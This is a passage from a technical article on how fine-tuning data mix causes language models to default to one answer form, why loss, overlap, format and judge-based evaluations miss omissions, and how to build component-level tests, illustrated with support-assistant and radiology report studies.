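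The effect also carried over to free text, though less completely. A judge model rated written answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as fully on the trained side, and the average default score rose from 4.00 to 6.09. When the prompt asked for the opposite side, the average score for following that instruction fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still above neutral. Many models that could no longer choose the requested option could therefore still argue for it, so the 0.9% figure overstates how much ability they had lost.

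The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained the one-sided models further, using only recognition questions about both sides. The models became steerable again but mostly kept the default. The similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts may account for some of the recovery. Even so, the remedy was more training data that included the missing contrast between the two sides.

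A replication on political survey questions had a milder result. The default reached 93%, but steerability fell only from 46% to 31%. Each setting had only one run, so the study can't show how much the results would vary by chance.

### Do learned templates explain short answers?

Even well-trained models can switch to a worse form after a trivial change to the prompt. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) added small restrictions, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the", to 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. A judge model scored the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side for comprehensiveness. All seven instruction-tuned models scored lower under the restrictions, with average losses ranging from 17% for Mistral 7B to 48% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Ten human raters, who assessed three of the models, found losses of similar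 size.

The scores of the base versions of three models changed much less on average, by −11%, −8% and +7%. But they also had less room to fall, since without restrictions the base models scored about 6 out of 10 and their tuned versions 8 to 9. Some single bans still had a larger effect. Banning "the" lowered the scores of the base versions of Llama and Mistral by 23% and 24%. The published compliance rates cover only the tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, which usually complied with the bans. If the base models often didn't comply, that could explain part of the difference.

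Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches a narrow set of response templates. In their account, a ban blocks tokens used in the usual template, and the model falls back on a minimal answer. If so, restrictions that interfere more with the template should do more harm, but the results for individual restrictions don't fit that prediction well.

| Restriction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
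|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | −31% | −24% | −71% |
| No semicolons | −26% | −13% | −42% |
| No lists | −17% | −3% | −18% |
| No commas or lists | −27% | −11% | −51% |

Banning semicolons did more harm than banning lists, even though semicolons are rare in ordinary explanations and lists are a central part of the usual layout. In all three models, banning both commas and lists also did less damage than banning commas alone, although it left the models fewer options. A likely reason is that the list ban also asked for "flowing prose paragraphs", which gave the models another full-length form to use.

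Llama's results under the colon ban also count against the idea that blocked tokens cause the loss in comprehensiveness. Llama broke that ban in about a third of its answers but still lost 28% of its comprehensiveness, nearly as much as under the comma ban, which it almost always followed.

A simpler explanation is that models have learned to treat such restrictions as a cue for a short, plain answer. That would still be a learned link between the prompt and the response form, but it wouldn't depend on losing a particular token. The study's other evidence fits this explanation at least as well. The researchers could predict much of the variation in answer length from a model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The models could also usually write fuller answers within the rules, but seldom did so on the first attempt. When Llama answered freely and then rewrote its answer under the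 ban, it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it answered under the ban directly. For Qwen, the figures were 59% and 13%.

These models had gone through extensive post-training, so a large amount of data had not prevented the problem. But the study didn't vary the amount of data, and it can't separate the effect of supervised examples from that of later preference training.

### Where the two sides conflict

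On ordinary prompts, the survey results and the one-sided results agree. Models learned to vary their answers when trained on the survey data, which contained many different answers to each question. The one-sided data always favored the same value, so a model that favors that value 100% of the time fits the data perfectly. The models trained on it learned to do this, as we would expect from the theorem.

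Another of Dierking and colleagues' results may only look like a conflict. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, using reward models built from simulated annotators who disagreed. When 75% of the labels favored one side, the strongest training setting produced a default of 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels. The 93% alone doesn't show that training exaggerated the majority view, because the measure counts the questions on which the trained side is the more likely answer. A model that gave that side a probability of exactly 75% on every question would score 100%.

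The conflict is about prompts that the training data don't cover. Skobelev and colleagues' guarantee applies to a prompt only if the model is close to the wanted distribution on that prompt. Dierking and colleagues' training data had no instructions to take the other side, and the model's ability to follow such instructions collapsed as its fit to neutral prompts improved, so the training loss alone would have shown only progress. Skobelev and colleagues didn't test whether their survey models could still follow unrelated instructions, so similar damage could have occurred there.

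So 10,000 more answers to typical messages could improve the company's assistant on those messages but make it less responsive to unusual ones. If the training data contain no requests for how to check a fix, a customer who explicitly asks for this might still get the short form. None of these studies increased the amount of data while keeping the mix fixed and then counted how often required components appeared, so the size of this risk is unknown.

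### What the extra examples must contain

More training data won't reliably teach a model a form of answer that never appears in the data. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small model that had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The researchers built training examples for longer strings by joining two shorter ones and using the longer of their two runs as the answer. This answer is wrong when the longest run crosses the join. For example, 01111 has a run of four and 11200 a run of two, but the joined string has a run of six. The researchers could filter out such cases, but then no training example had a run longer than those in its two parts.

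After eight rounds of training on longer and longer strings, overall accuracy was high, but it fell sharply on runs that crossed the join and was close to zero when such a run was three symbols longer than any run in the parts. Filtering out the wrong labels didn't help. The longest answers in the training data set a similar limit on output length.

Models can sometimes fill such gaps. In an addition task, the training data excluded every sum that carried a digit across the boundary between two blocks, but the model still learned to solve them. It had seen carries within blocks, which may have been enough to learn the operation.

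Shin and colleagues ran a more realistic test using chains of Bash commands, which are instructions to a computer's command line. They taught a model 119 commands individually but kept 30 of them out of its training on chains. The model got 88% of chains right when all their commands had appeared in training chains, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. By analogy, the support assistant might learn to write verification steps from separate examples and still often leave them out of full answers.

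When the data do contain the rare form, the next question is how many examples it takes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, treat fine-tuning as a contest between a target behavior and competing behaviors that the model may already favor. The prior barrier *B* is the logarithm of how many times more support the strongest competitor has at the start. The distinguishing evidence ε is the average amount by which an example favors the target over the competitor that is hardest to rule out, measured in log-probability. Above a certain minimum sample size, a sufficient number of examples for a target that starts behind is

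$$n\ge\frac{8}{\varepsilon}\left(B+\log\frac{1}{m\,\delta}\right)$$

Here *m* is the share of initial support that lies very close to the target, and δ is the share that may remain with competitors after training.

In the support data, short-form answers are equally consistent with adding the step when it is needed (the target) and hardly ever adding it (the competitor). Only full-form answers distinguish the two. Suppose each full-form answer contributes evidence of 1, so ε is 0.1 in the 9-to-1 mix, and let *m* be 0.1 and δ be 0.05. The formula then gives about 980 examples if the competitor starts with 1,000 times the target's support, and about 420 if they start with equal support. With 99 short answers for every full one, ε falls to 0.01 and the 980 rises to about 9,800. With no full-form answers, ε is zero and no amount of data is enough.

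These figures are illustrative, since the formula comes from an idealized model of fine-tuning and gives a safe number of examples rather than the smallest. But they show why the content of the examples matters so much. A tenfold drop in useful evidence per example multiplies the number required by ten, while a thousandfold disadvantage at the start little more than doubles it.

Wang and colleagues used this theory to build PASS, a method that selects informative examples and favors skills with high barriers. Training Mistral 7B on 5,000 examples chosen by PASS gave an average score of 51.5 on five kinds of task, against 50.9 for the best rival method with 10,000. Favoring high-barrier skills added only 0.3 to 0.6 points over dividing the examples equally, and on Qwen 2.5 7B, 10,000 random examples did as well as 10,000 chosen ones. The tests measured skills such as mathematics, not response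 forms, so they give little direct support for using PASS to fix a default.

The mix matters in the support example even without that theory. Suppose the assistant still relies only on the word "scheduled". Another 10,000 answers in the old mix would not change its behavior, but adding 1,000 full-form answers and no short ones would raise the probability of a verification step from 40% to 57% when the word appears. The assistant would then add the step in 60 of the 100 test cases that need it, but also in 90 of the 900 that don't.

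## Why ordinary scores miss the failure

Suppose the company must choose between two fine-tuned versions of its support assistant. Model A never writes the verification step. Model B writes it for 70% of the messages that need it and 3% of those that don't. When either model uses the right form, its content is correct 95% of the time. The company runs both on its 1,000 test messages, 100 of which need the step.

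Model A uses the right form in all 900 short-form cases and in none of the 100 cases that need an extra step. Model B adds the step unnecessarily in 27 of the 900, which leaves 873 in the right form, and includes it in 70 of the 100 that need it, for a total of 943.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer accuracy | 0.95 × 900 / 1,000 = 85.5% | 0.95 × 943 / 1,000 = 89.6% |
| Correct include-or-omit decisions | 4,900 / 5,000 = 98.0% | 4,943 / 5,000 = 98.9% |
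| Presence recall | 0 / 100 = 0% | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| False-addition rate | 0 / 900 = 0% | 27 / 900 = 3% |

Whole-answer accuracy counts an answer as right only if both its form and its content are right. The second measure checks whether the model was right to include or omit each of the five possible parts of each answer. Model A makes 100 wrong decisions out of 5,000, and model B makes 57 (30 missing steps and 27 unnecessary ones). *Presence recall* is how often the model includes a part when it is required, and the *false-addition rate* is how often the model includes a part when it is not required.

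The two models differ by 70 points in presence recall but by only 4.1 points in whole-answer accuracy and 0.9 points in include-or-omit decisions. If *s* is the share of cases that need the step, *r* the presence recall, *f* the false-addition rate and *c* the share of right-form answers with correct content, then

$$\text{whole-answer accuracy}=c\,\bigl[(1-s)(1-f)+s\,r\bigr]$$

With *s* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.95, raising presence recall from 0 to 100% adds only 9.5 points. The same increase adds 2 points to the include-or-omit score, because that score also averages over four parts that every answer contains.

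Other differences between the models can easily hide a gap this small. If model A's content were correct 99.5% of the time, it would match model B's accuracy without writing any verification steps. On a smaller test of 200 messages, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points, so a 4.1-point gap could easily be due to chance. Yet on those same messages, model A would include about 0 of the 20 required verification steps and model B about 14.

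The model with the default can even have the highest whole-answer accuracy. The assistant that received 1,000 extra full-form answers in the previous section included the step in 60 of the 100 cases that need it and in 90 of the 900 that don't. It scores 82.7%, below model A's 85.5%. But if an unnecessary step does one unit of harm and a missing step does three, model A's errors do 300 units of harm and the other assistant's do 210.

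The score also depends on the mix of test cases. If half the messages needed the step, model A would score 47.5% and model B 79.3%, with no change to either model. The mix can differ this much in real datasets. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that 41.3% of the training reports in a widely used set of chest X-rays had the label "No Finding", compared with 19.8% of the test reports. A model that called every X-ray normal would be right about twice as often on the training reports as on the test reports.

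*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning can remove the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, and that scores based only on the final answer can hide this. Three of the four models the paper discusses mainly left the reasoning empty or skipped it, while the fourth, Olmo-3-7B, mainly cut it short.

### Average loss

Developers usually track the average loss on held-out examples during fine-tuning. In the dilution example, perfectly learning which form of answer to give might lower the support assistant's average loss by only 0.002 per token. The averaging that weakens the training signal also makes the fault almost invisible on the loss curve, and the loss on one component can even rise while the total falls. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes the same dilution in a model that screens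 requests for safety and writes long arguments before a one-word label.

The way developers compute the loss also hides the fault. The model predicts each token from the preceding text of the reference answer, not from its own output. In a full-form answer, the verification step takes up 50 tokens, and only the first tests whether the model would begin the step. The model is given the start of the step before it predicts the other 49, so it can get a low loss on them even if it would never start a verification step itself.

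Greedy decoding also has a threshold that the loss lacks. If the model gives the step a probability of 0.49 in every case that needs it, and the end token gets the rest, presence recall is 0%. Raising the probability to 0.51 brings recall to 100% but lowers the loss by 0.04 on one token per answer. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.45 lowers the loss on that token by 3.8 but doesn't change any answers.

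A lower average loss may also mean only that the text contains more easy tokens. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared fine-tuning on reasoning written by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The overall loss was lower on DeepSeek-R1's text because it had a larger share of routine tokens, such as those in "3 + 2 = 5". The loss on key reasoning words was about the same for both.

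A 2024 result described in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) suggests how much the choice of tokens can matter when measuring perplexity (the exponential of the average loss). Perplexity on the 9% of tokens that the method marked as key had a correlation of about −0.96 with task performance, while perplexity on the other 91% had a correlation close to zero. The result concerns natural text, so the 9% figure may not hold for fine-tuned answers.

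### Word overlap

When test cases come with reference answers, evaluators often measure how closely the wording of the generated text matches the reference. BLEU counts short runs of words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, allowing gaps, and combines the fractions of the two texts that it covers. BERTScore compares words using vectors from a language model, which gives some credit for synonyms.

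None of these measures gives extra weight to the words that matter most. Suppose a full-form reference has 200 words, and a model writes the first 150 exactly but leaves out the verification step. All of its words match, and they cover 75% of the reference, so its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.86. Another model writes a complete and correct 200-word answer in its own words, and 140 of them match the reference in order, so it scores 0.70. *RadEval* (2025), which presents a toolkit for scoring radiology reports, similarly says that such measures perform poorly in that field because they penalize paraphrases and don't check clinical correctness.

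In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model to write chest X-ray reports, then compared its overlap scores under greedy decoding and under sampling at several temperatures.

| | Greedy decoding | Sampling at temperature 0.7 | Real reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct reports | 0.3% | 97% | 82% |
| BERTScore | 0.78 | 0.73 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.19 | – |

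On a sample of 2,000 X-rays, 0.3% is about six different reports. Greedy and beam search used only 22 to 38 distinct terms, about 5% of the vocabulary in the real reports, but still got better overlap scores than sampling. The most likely wording of a normal finding is also the wording that most references use, so repeating it produces matches across the test set. Sampling replaces some of that wording with less common phrases.

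This comparison shows that a model can score well on overlap even when its reports barely vary between patients, but it doesn't show that the sampled reports were medically better. Some sampling settings introduced false associations, such as linking collapsed lungs to male patients, and no clinicians reviewed the reports.

### The CT reports

The study of chest CT reports by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues provides stronger evidence because it also measured which findings the reports mentioned. It used CT-RATE, a public collection of 25,678 chest CT studies with radiologists' reports. The researchers tested four existing models (CT-CHAT, SAMF, Reg2Rg and HULU-Med) and their own system, CLarGen.

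The researchers checked the findings in every report with a text classifier that extracted 18 labels, such as lung nodule or pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart). The F1 score for a finding combines precision, the share of its mentions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual cases that the reports mention. Macro-F1 averages this score over all 18 findings, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one. The researchers also reported recall separately for the rarest quarter and the most common quarter of findings.

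| Model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Macro-F1 | Recall, rare findings | Recall, common findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMF | 0.388 | 0.269 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.187 |
| CT-CHAT | 0.382 | 0.277 | 0.189 | 0.035 | 0.207 |
| HULU-Med | 0.340 | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.300 |
| Reg2Rg | 0.245 | 0.275 | 0.185 | 0.088 | 0.195 |
| CLarGen | 0.298 | 0.208 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.622 |

SAMF has the highest ROUGE-L score but the lowest macro-F1, and its recall on rare findings is zero. CLarGen has by far the highest macro-F1, even though its BLEU score is the lowest. Anyone choosing a model by word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L and BLEU would pick SAMF or CT-CHAT.

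Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also report negative correlations between overlap and macro-F1, as strong as −0.91 for METEOR, another overlap measure. But these correlations come from five systems, and CLarGen accounts for most of the effect. Among the other four, the correlation in the main results is only about −0.3. It is safer to conclude that a system with a high overlap score can have almost any clinical quality.

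Measures of variety would not have caught every failure either, because reports can differ in wording and still omit rare findings. On a shared subset of 1,564 scans, 99% of HULU-Med's reports were distinct, compared with 97% of the real ones, yet the model missed about 94% of the rare findings.

The share of labels a report gets right has the same weakness as the include-or-omit score. By this measure, a single stock report of a normal chest, used for every scan, would beat CLarGen, the best system in the study. The average scan has 3.43 of the 18 findings, so the stock report would get about 14.57 labels right, or 81%. CLarGen mentions 5.25 findings per report and leaves out 34% of those present. That works out to about 2.25 correct findings, 3.00 false ones and 1.18 missed ones, so it gets about 77% of the labels right.

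CLarGen's main weakness is its precision of 0.405, which is lower than CT-CHAT's 0.493 and means that more than half of the findings it reports aren't there. Whether its extra recall justifies these false alarms depends on how bad a missed finding is compared with an unnecessary follow-up.

#### How CLarGen works

CLarGen splits the work into three stages. A detector identifies which of the 18 findings are present. It takes features from a fixed image encoder and learns a separate query for each finding, which picks out the relevant parts of the scan. Its training gives less weight to cases it already gets right with confidence, using a focal loss, and more weight to rarer findings.

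A retrieval stage then selects five reports from the training set based on their similarity to the scan, how well their findings agree with the detector's, and whether they cover findings missing from the reports already selected. Finally, a medical language model, MedGemma-27B, writes the new report from the detected findings, the five examples and any patient details. The researchers did not fine-tune this model, so it could not learn the stock report from their data.

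The strongest evidence for separating detection from writing comes from two models that used the same image encoder as CLarGen but wrote reports directly from the images. They mentioned only 1.51 and 1.97 findings per report. Their macro-F1 scores were 0.240 and 0.316, compared with 0.497 for CLarGen in the same test. They left out 69% and 60% of the findings that CLarGen's detector had correctly identified, while CLarGen's writer left out 12%. However, CLarGen's writer also repeated 84% of the detector's false findings.

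Other tests changed one part of the system at a time.

| Change | ROUGE-L | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by image similarity only | 0.330 | 0.393 |
| Retrieval by image–text similarity | 0.347 | 0.446 |
| Retrieval guided by detected findings | 0.298 | 0.486 |
| Writer given the image only (fine-tuned) | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| Writer given detected findings only | 0.120 | 0.408 |
| Writer given example reports only | 0.324 | 0.417 |
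| Writer given findings and example reports | 0.310 | 0.497 |

Here too, word overlap mostly measures style. When the writer got only the list of findings, with no reports to imitate, it had the lowest ROUGE-L score in the table but conveyed the findings much better than the fine-tuned model with the highest score.

These tests don't isolate the effect of weighting the loss. CLarGen also differs from the existing models in its direct training on labels, its retrieval and its fixed writer, and no test trained the same detector with an unweighted loss. The weighting may have helped with rare findings, but direct training on labels alone could account for much of the gain.

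The main result doesn't seem to depend on the classifier that extracted the labels. When three other language models extracted them instead, CLarGen's lead over CT-CHAT stayed between 0.28 and 0.32. But all the results come from one collection of chest scans, and the labels record only whether a finding appears, not whether the report describes its size or location correctly.

### Format checks

Software that passes a model's output to another program often checks its format first. A validator compares the output with a schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type of value each may hold. The validator doesn't use the source, so it can't detect false values or empty fields that should have been filled.

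Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, passed the format check 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference exactly, and only 46.9% of its responses were entirely correct. Strict matching makes this gap look somewhat worse than it is. For example, "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American". *ExtractBench* (2026) found a wider gap in one domain, where 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed its correctness test.

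Most of these errors concern content, but a default form can pass a format check just as easily. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracting data from government forms and told them to enter "null" for missing values. Some small models returned the right structure with most of the fields empty. Because null is a valid entry, even a form with nothing filled in can pass. Other small models returned a copy of the schema's structure instead of the data, which lowered their scores by 45 to 65 points. Models of that size can learn the task, since fine-tuning for extraction raised the score of one with 2 billion parameters from 9.7% to 90.8%.

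If the support assistant wrote its answers in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with an optional field for the verification step, all of model A's answers would pass. Making the field required wouldn't solve the problem, because the model could fill it with "not applicable" every time.

### Model judges

Omissions are hard for a language model judge to detect because they leave no text to check, even though the judge's ability to interpret meaning should help.

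Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges notice errors in clinical notes written from transcripts of consultations. They made flawed copies of correct notes, removing a fact in 293 cases and adding or altering one in 202. Eight versions of a judge, which differed in their instructions, form of answer and number of votes, scored each note against the transcript. When a fact had been added or altered, the judges scored the flawed note below the original 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

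In practice, a judge sees one note, with no correct version to compare it with. The version of the judge that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct notes. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness raised detection to 40–42%, but these judges also flagged 32% of the correct notes, so the instruction mostly made them more likely to flag any note.

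These figures don't set a limit for all judges, because the eight versions all used one model with its extended reasoning turned off. A judge from another model family caught about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms, though it also used some reasoning. Detection also improved when the judge first listed the transcript's facts and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues work for a company that runs such judges. They built the notes with added or altered facts earlier than most of the others, but the gap between the two kinds of error widened slightly when they left out the omission notes that weren't built in a uniform way.

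Judges do worse when they are given less of the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a fluent, careful answer that offered no guess, which human annotators had marked as contradicting its source. A judge given only the answer found no error in three runs. When it was also given the three source passages, it flagged the answer. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a judge did not make up for the missing source. Access to the source matters for stock refusals and reports that there is nothing to report, because they look reasonable until someone compares them with the input.

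Judges can also give credit for style. In the CT study, Gemini 2.5 compared each generated report with the radiologist's report and rated it on five criteria. The four existing models scored high on radiology style but much lower on factual accuracy and clinical safety. The clinical problems showed up in the scores because Gemini had the radiologist's report and rated accuracy separately. Averaging the five scores would let good style offset missing findings.

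A judge or metric that checks only for false statements can also miss this failure, because a model can avoid errors by saying very little. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often X-ray reports included information that the model couldn't have known, such as comparisons with earlier scans. One existing system, MedCLIP, did so in 26% of its reports, compared with 52% and 76% for two similar systems. But MedCLIP drew on the same few sentences for every patient, and its F1 score for findings was only 0.122, so the researchers discounted its lower rate.

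### How general is the problem?

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) argues that many AI failures share this structure. She defines it as a case where a system is failing, every measure in use gives a value normal for a working system, and no other signal reveals the fault. She distinguishes cases where a better measure would reveal the failure from cases where no available signal could.

The definition is useful, but the paper's examples don't fully support its general claim. Of its four examples from training, one is a documented software bug that distorted a model's updates. The other three are known problems that the paper reinterprets, including one in which reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers while its reward rises. Bajaj argues that ordinary training measures would miss this narrowing, but she doesn't test this experimentally. The closest measurement is in a 2026 study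 by Pandey, which she cites. In that study, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

Bajaj also classified 36 public incidents and found that 19 (53%) had set off no alert. Five of these were failures of evaluation, which her scheme treats as silent by definition. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. She assigned the labels herself. A second annotator checked 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, but that person also wrote the Pandey study. The incidents came largely from court records, regulators and the press, so they can't show how common silent failures are among AI systems, let alone among fine-tuned models that default to one form of answer.

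In Bajaj's terms, a better measure would reveal model A's fault, since the company could find it by counting verification steps in the answers it already has. This works only if some test messages need the step. If all 1,000 messages needed the short form, model A would score 95.0% and model B 92.2%, and no measure applied to those answers could show what model A leaves out.

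## Building a test that scores each part of an answer

Testing each part of an answer reliably takes preparation, which the company should finish before training starts so that nobody adjusts the test to suit a model they already like.

### Step 1: List the components

The first task is to list every part an answer can have, with rules for when each part is required and what counts as including it.

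| Component | Required when | Present if the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Always | Describes the fault the customer reported |
| Cause | Always | Names a likely cause |
| Fix | Always | Gives an action the customer can take |
| Link | Always | Links to a help page |
| Verification step | The fix changes something the customer can't see | Says where to look and what a good result looks like |

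The last column keeps a model from passing with filler. Under this rule, "Check that it worked" is not a verification step.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) shows how such a list can work. A team had built a system that turned shift logs into summaries for the next crew. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. The team then listed every output field in a spreadsheet next to its source in the log. Over half of the fields only repeated a value from the log, so ordinary software, rather than the model, could fill them in.

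Quiet shifts made the rules harder to write, because an empty section could mean that nothing had happened or that the model had dropped something. In the team's final design, when the system finds nothing, it adds an entry saying so and listing what it examined. A test's scorer should make the same distinction by recording whether each section has a finding, has a statement that there are none, or is missing. If the log contains a finding but the section has a statement that there are none, that is also an omission.

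### Step 2: Label the cases

Next, someone who has not seen any model's answers decides which components each test message requires, because reading a fluent answer without a verification step can lead a person to think the step wasn't needed. Ideally, two people label each message independently and use their disagreements to clarify the rules. Messages that suit either form should be excluded from both presence recall and the false-addition rate.

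For some formal tasks, a program can do the labeling. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested models on formal arguments and used a program to work out which claims hold up. When they rescored the answers with a second, independently written program, no overall score changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Human labels are less exact. In the Structured Output Benchmark, Singh and colleagues estimated from samples that about 3% of the text records still contained an error after a person and a model had reviewed them.

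A 3% labeling error rate distorts the score for the rare form the most. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 support messages need the short form and 100 need the full form, and labelers mislabel 3% of each group. They give the full-form label to 27 of the 900 and to 97 of the 100. Of these 124 messages, 22% don't need a verification step, so a perfect model would have a presence recall of only 78%. Checking every message with the full-form label a second time would remove most of this error with little extra work.

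### Step 3: Over-sample the rare forms

If 1% of messages require a certain form, a random sample needs about 10,000 messages to include 100 of them. Collecting a fixed number of cases for each form and reporting each form's results separately takes less work.

How many cases are enough depends on what the company wants to rule out. If a model includes a component at a true rate of *p*, the chance that it never does so in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing no successes:

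$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well once *n* reaches about 30.

| Cases that require the component | Highest rate compatible with no successes | Approximate margin of error if recall is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | ±28 points |
| 20 | 14% | ±20 points |
| 100 | 3% | ±9 points |
| 200 | 1.5% | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±3 points |

With only ten cases, a model that writes the step a quarter of the time may omit it from all ten by chance, and so look the same as a model that never writes it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports much firmer evidence of a default. Before fine-tuning, models given questions in Greek produced 1,000 chains of reasoning, none of them in Greek, which puts the true rate of Greek reasoning at 0.3% or less.

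*Decoupling Logic from Persona* (2026) shows how little can be concluded from 20 cases. It measures how often small models return an empty structured answer. Where it found no failures in 20 runs, it gives an upper limit of 16% on the failure rate. (The table above has 14% because it uses a one-sided limit.) Even 5 failures in 20 against none was weak evidence of a difference, with a p-value of 0.047 that rose to 0.141 after correction for multiple comparisons.

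The way testers find rare cases can also distort the result. The assistant trained on 1,000 extra full-form answers relies only on the word "scheduled", which gives it a presence recall of 60%. If the company collected its full-form cases by searching for "scheduled", all of them would contain the word and the measured presence recall would be 100%. It is safer to draw the cases from several sources, such as follow-up complaints and staff records of settings that customers can't see.

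### Step 4: Score presence and content separately

Each component gets three scores. Presence recall and the false-addition rate, both introduced earlier, measure whether the component appears. *Content accuracy* is the share of correct components among the required ones that the model included. If a model includes the verification step in 70% of the cases that need it and 90% of those steps are correct, then 63% of the cases that need the step get a correct one, 7% get a wrong one, and 30% get none.

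The Structured Output Benchmark, by Singh and colleagues, reports seven measures, including whether the output is valid, how many required fields it contains (path recall), and how many of their values are exactly right (value accuracy). But it sets the field and value scores to zero whenever an output is invalid, so a low score can come from invalid output rather than missing fields or wrong values. On text, value accuracy was 82.5% for GPT-5.4 and 69.3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

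Most of that 13-point gap comes from invalid outputs, which score zero. Only 85.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs were valid, compared with 99.9% for GPT-5.4. Dividing value accuracy by path recall gives a rough content accuracy of 81% for GPT-OSS-20B and 83% for GPT-5.4. Invalid outputs also account for most of GPT-OSS-20B's missing fields. Its path recall was 85.3% overall, but its valid outputs contained about 99% of the fields.

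#### Misplaced content

A component can also be correct but in the wrong place. *Where vs What* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes placement errors, where the right value is in the wrong position, from value errors, where the wrong value is in the right position. On the paper's most complex tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash misplaced 35% of the values it recalled, even with reasoning turned on, and Qwen2.5-7B misplaced 74%.

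A revised version of *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) gave models 48 flat records to convert to nested JSON. The input contained every value and the rules for where it belonged, so a model couldn't fail by misreading a source. On one structure, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. A scorer that looked for each value anywhere in the output would have rated the model nearly perfect, while one that looked only in the expected place would have treated almost half the data as missing or wrong.

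The distinction matters because different placement errors needed different fixes. Some models put records under the wrong group, and sorting the input into the order of the output nearly eliminated this. Others broke the nesting, and writing each record with its full path mostly fixed that. With Ministral 3 8B, sorting alone gave 17 perfect outputs out of 24, paths alone gave none, and both together gave 24. In the support example, a verification step that appears before the fix is a placement error. A scorer that checks only the end of the answer would mark the step as missing, and the company might look for extra training examples it doesn't need.

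#### Incomplete and incorrect answers

Deveci and colleagues report two scores for each ArgGYM task, one for complete success and one for partial credit. When models had to give the status of several claims, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 for partial credit but got everything right in only 35.8% of cases. The gap between the two scores doesn't show whether the model left claims out or judged them wrongly.

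Of 11,671 failed answers from 20 model configurations on six analysis tasks, 82.6% contained a wrong judgment, 6.9% were merely incomplete, and 0.1% were correct but in the wrong layout. In the claim-status task, only one of 1,947 failures was merely incomplete, compared with 22% of failures in a task about why a claim fails.

These results look very different from those in cancer care and operational planning, where omissions far outnumbered errors. The type of task probably explains much of the difference, but the sorting rule also contributes. An ArgGYM answer with both a wrong judgment and a missing item counts only as a wrong judgment, so 6.9% is a lower limit on the share with something missing. Scoring every component of every answer avoids this problem because an answer can then count toward both faults.

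### Step 5: Fill in a form table

A *form table* compares the form each case required with the form the model gave. Suppose the company tests a third version of its assistant, model C, on 300 short-form and 200 full-form messages.

| Required form | Model gave short form | Model gave full form | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 288 | 9 | 3 | 300 |
| Full | 60 | 136 | 4 | 200 |

Model C partly defaults to the short form. It used the short form for 60 of the 200 messages that needed the full form (30%), but used the full form for only 9 of the 300 that needed the short one (3%). A model that had collapsed completely, such as model A, would have all 500 cases in the short-form column. A model that had learned how often to use each form but not when would have about the same percentages in both rows.

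The seven answers under "Other" all lack the help link. The four in the second row still contain a verification step, so the step's presence recall is 140 out of 200, or 70%, while the full form was right in 68% of cases. Once the table has located the problem, the component scores show which part is missing.

If managers want a single figure, the company has to weight the rows by their real frequencies. Model C used the right form in 96% of the short-form cases and 68% of the full-form ones. The company receives nine short-form messages for every full-form one, so the weighted figure is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 68, or 93.2%. The unweighted figure is 84.8%, because full-form cases make up a larger share of the test than of real messages.

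Precision also changes with the mix of messages. In this test, 94% of the verification steps were needed (140 of 149), but with real messages the figure would be about 72%. The mix doesn't affect presence recall or the false-addition rate, because each uses only one row of the table.

### Step 6: Add contrast pairs

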